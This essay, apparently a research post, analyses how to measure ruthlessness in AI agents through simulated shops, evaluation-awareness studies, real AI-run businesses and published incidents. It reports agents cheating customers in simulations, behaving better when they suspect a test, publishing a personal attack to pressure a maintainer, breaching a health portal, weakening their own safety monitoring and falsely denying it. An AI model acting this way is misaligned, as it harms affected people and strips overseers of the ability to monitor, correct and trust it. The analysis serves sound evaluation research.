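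Fable 5 is harder to interpret. It called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later in the same run considered presenting a price agreement as "market stabilization". Yet it refused to commit insurance fraud even when the researchers tried to make it. Andon Labs tentatively suggests that Fable 5 avoids the misconduct that is easiest to detect rather than the misconduct that does the most harm, which would make it ruthless. Alternatively, the model might have learned a firm side constraint against fraud that was too narrow to cover lies told while bargaining. Testers could compare these explanations by giving Fable 5 a chance to commit fraud that nobody could detect.

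Awareness of the simulation complicates all of this. Fable 5 reasoned that it could "reasonably skip" a refund because the customers were "part of the simulation anyway". Even a kind agent might think this way, because it is harmless to cheat someone who doesn't exist. Suppose the shop agent at w = 1 thinks there is a chance q that its customers are real. Its expected score for cheating is

130 − 40q,

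so it will cheat whenever q is below 75%. It cares about harm exactly as much as before, but doesn't expect to do any. A tester who saw only the cheating might wrongly conclude that w was low. The agent could still be dangerous, because it might mistake real customers for simulated ones.

A model that thinks it is being tested may also behave better than usual. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task with a tempting shortcut, with and without a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of attempts without the line and 7% with it, compared with 57% and 53% for Fable 5.1. peralice calls these results very tentative because the work took only a couple of days and tested a single prompt change.

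We therefore can't correct a model's test results by assuming that it would behave better, or worse, in the real world. Anthropic's audits have the same problem. In 43% of automated audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, reviewers judged that the model's awareness of being tested had shaped a real choice (cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). Anthropic reported this rate, but cheema found little or no estimate of whether the awareness made the model's conduct look better or worse.

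### Real shops and customers

Giving a model a real business is one way to avoid the problem. In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small automated shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the model came close to success but failed in "curious ways". Its prompt contained an instruction to generate profits by stocking popular products from wholesalers, in the same words as Vending-Bench 2, and a warning that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below $0.

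Sonnet 3.7 ran the office shop unsuccessfully in 2025, while newer models cheated and succeeded in the simulation in 2026. This contrast doesn't establish that models became ruthless as they became more capable, because the customers, the length of the task and part of the prompt changed along with the model. A fair comparison would put Sonnet 3.7 in the simulation or a newer Claude model in the office shop.

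Andon Labs has since run many more real businesses. By August 2025, its seven vending machines had served more than 500 people and sold over $14,000 of goods, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). It later opened a shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm, where AI managers posted job ads, interviewed people by phone and hired them. Petersson says both businesses are generally doing poorly. At the café, Google's Gemini agreed to give a customer a 99% discount. The GPT model that replaced it refused to give an influencer free food or drink in exchange for publicity, though Petersson thought the trade might have been a good deal. Giving too much away is a different failing from ruthlessness, and it would look only like incompetence in a simulation scored by profit.

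The newest results come from Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, in which AI models think up their own businesses and run them with real money. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses on 30 November, with $1,000 for each business and no human help. The rules banned unsolicited sales contact and required delivery within 24 hours and easy refunds. All 15 businesses lost money. One that sold printed funeral programmes made two sales and lost $503.

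GPT-6.2 Astra came first, with an average loss of $89 and no sales. It spent little on advertising and refused to accept websites' terms of service. An agent that spent nothing would have beaten every model in the test, so the ranking is a poor measure of business ability or restraint. The experiment shows that these models are still far from earning money reliably in the real world, at least within three days. A high score in the simulation is therefore weak evidence that a model could profit from ruthlessness outside it.

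Real businesses also produce events that nobody can repeat. A listener asked Gemini, which was running a radio station, to play a song closely associated with Nazi marches, and it did. To measure how often models would do this, Andon Labs copied the station's accumulated history into a simulation and sent the same request to several models, 25 times each. Grok 4.3 played the song in over 90% of trials and Gemini 3.5 Flash in about half. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 never played it, so it is fairly certain that their true rates in this situation are below about 11%. Petersson says that models given a real history show far fewer signs of suspecting a simulation, especially in the first few turns.

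In some of its written reasoning, Gemini mentioned the song's history and the need for care before playing it anyway. So it knew about the problem, but it had nothing obvious to gain from playing the song. That looks more like being too ready to do what it was asked than like ruthlessness.

### Incidents outside the laboratory

Companies and ordinary users now give agents work that affects people who never agreed to be part of an experiment. Anthropic (2026) describes a volunteer software maintainer who rejected a contribution from an autonomous agent. The agent then published a personal attack on him to pressure him into changing his mind. This is closer to ruthlessness than passing a faulty test is, because the agent targeted a person to get its way.

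By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases in which its agents misbehaved, most from May or June, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026). In June, an OpenAI agent also breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. Australia's prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026).

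On 20 October, OpenAI described two recent cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026) that the company thought this might be "benign" over-persistence, meaning that the agents had pushed too hard to complete their tasks, but that it had no satisfying explanation.

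These cases show that such things can happen, but we can't calculate a rate without knowing how many tasks the agents performed and how many cases the company missed or didn't publish. If its monitors caught a tenth of the incidents and it published half of those, 19 published cases would mean 380 incidents. A company that watches its agents closely and reports what it finds could therefore look worse than one that does neither.

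GPT made this kind of mistake about the Stockholm café. When the Andon Labs team asked it to justify the opening hours, it replied that they were ideal because the records showed no sales at other times, but the café had always been closed at those times. Similarly, a company may have no published incidents only because nobody there was looking for them.

Developers can measure how often a model misbehaves by turning an incident into a test. After an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would exceed its permissions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its normal safeguards, went beyond the authorised target in 48% of cases, and that the GPT-6 Astra model never did. OpenAI chose the tasks because they were likely to cause trouble, so the rate in ordinary work could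 be far lower. To estimate that rate, a company would have to sample ordinary work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes such a forecast, based on simulated deployment with traffic from the company's own use of Codex, its programming agent.

### Over-persistence or indifference?

OpenAI's suggestion of over-persistence matters because a stubborn agent that cares about people needs a different remedy from an agent that doesn't care about them, but the two can make identical choices. Suppose each can finish a task only by doing some harm. The stubborn agent values finishing at 60 points and subtracts one point for each unit of harm. A nearly indifferent agent values finishing at only 6 points but subtracts just 0.1 for each unit of harm. Both will go ahead if the harm is below 60 units and stop if it is above 60, so someone who knows only what they did to finish the task can't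 tell them apart.

The difference appears if the agent can also finish in a slower, harmless way that takes 10 points of extra effort. Suppose the shortcut does 40 units of harm.

| | Harmful shortcut | Slow, harmless route | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stubborn agent | 60 − 40 = 20 | 60 − 10 = 50 | Harmless route |
| Nearly indifferent agent | 6 − 4 = 2 | 6 − 10 = −4 | Harmful shortcut |

The stubborn agent wants to finish its task enough to do the extra work a harmless route requires, while the nearly indifferent one would rather hurt someone than make the effort. Incident reports rarely include whether the agent knew of a harmless route or how much more effort it would have taken, so investigators would have to recreate the situation and add a harmless route.

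The agents might also have misunderstood their instructions. If an agent believed it had permission to change the monitoring, telling it plainly that it didn't should stop it. The false denial in one of OpenAI's cases raises some doubt about this explanation, since an agent that thinks it has permission has less reason to hide what it did. But the denial doesn't prove that the agent was indifferent to people. A stubborn agent might lie to keep anyone from interrupting its task, and a confused one might give a wrong account of its own actions.

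Investigators could copy the agent's real working history, as Andon Labs did with the radio station, and repeat the decision with clearer instructions in some trials and a harmless route in others. The agent would have to believe the work was real. If it suspected a test, it might take the harmless route because it thought someone was watching.
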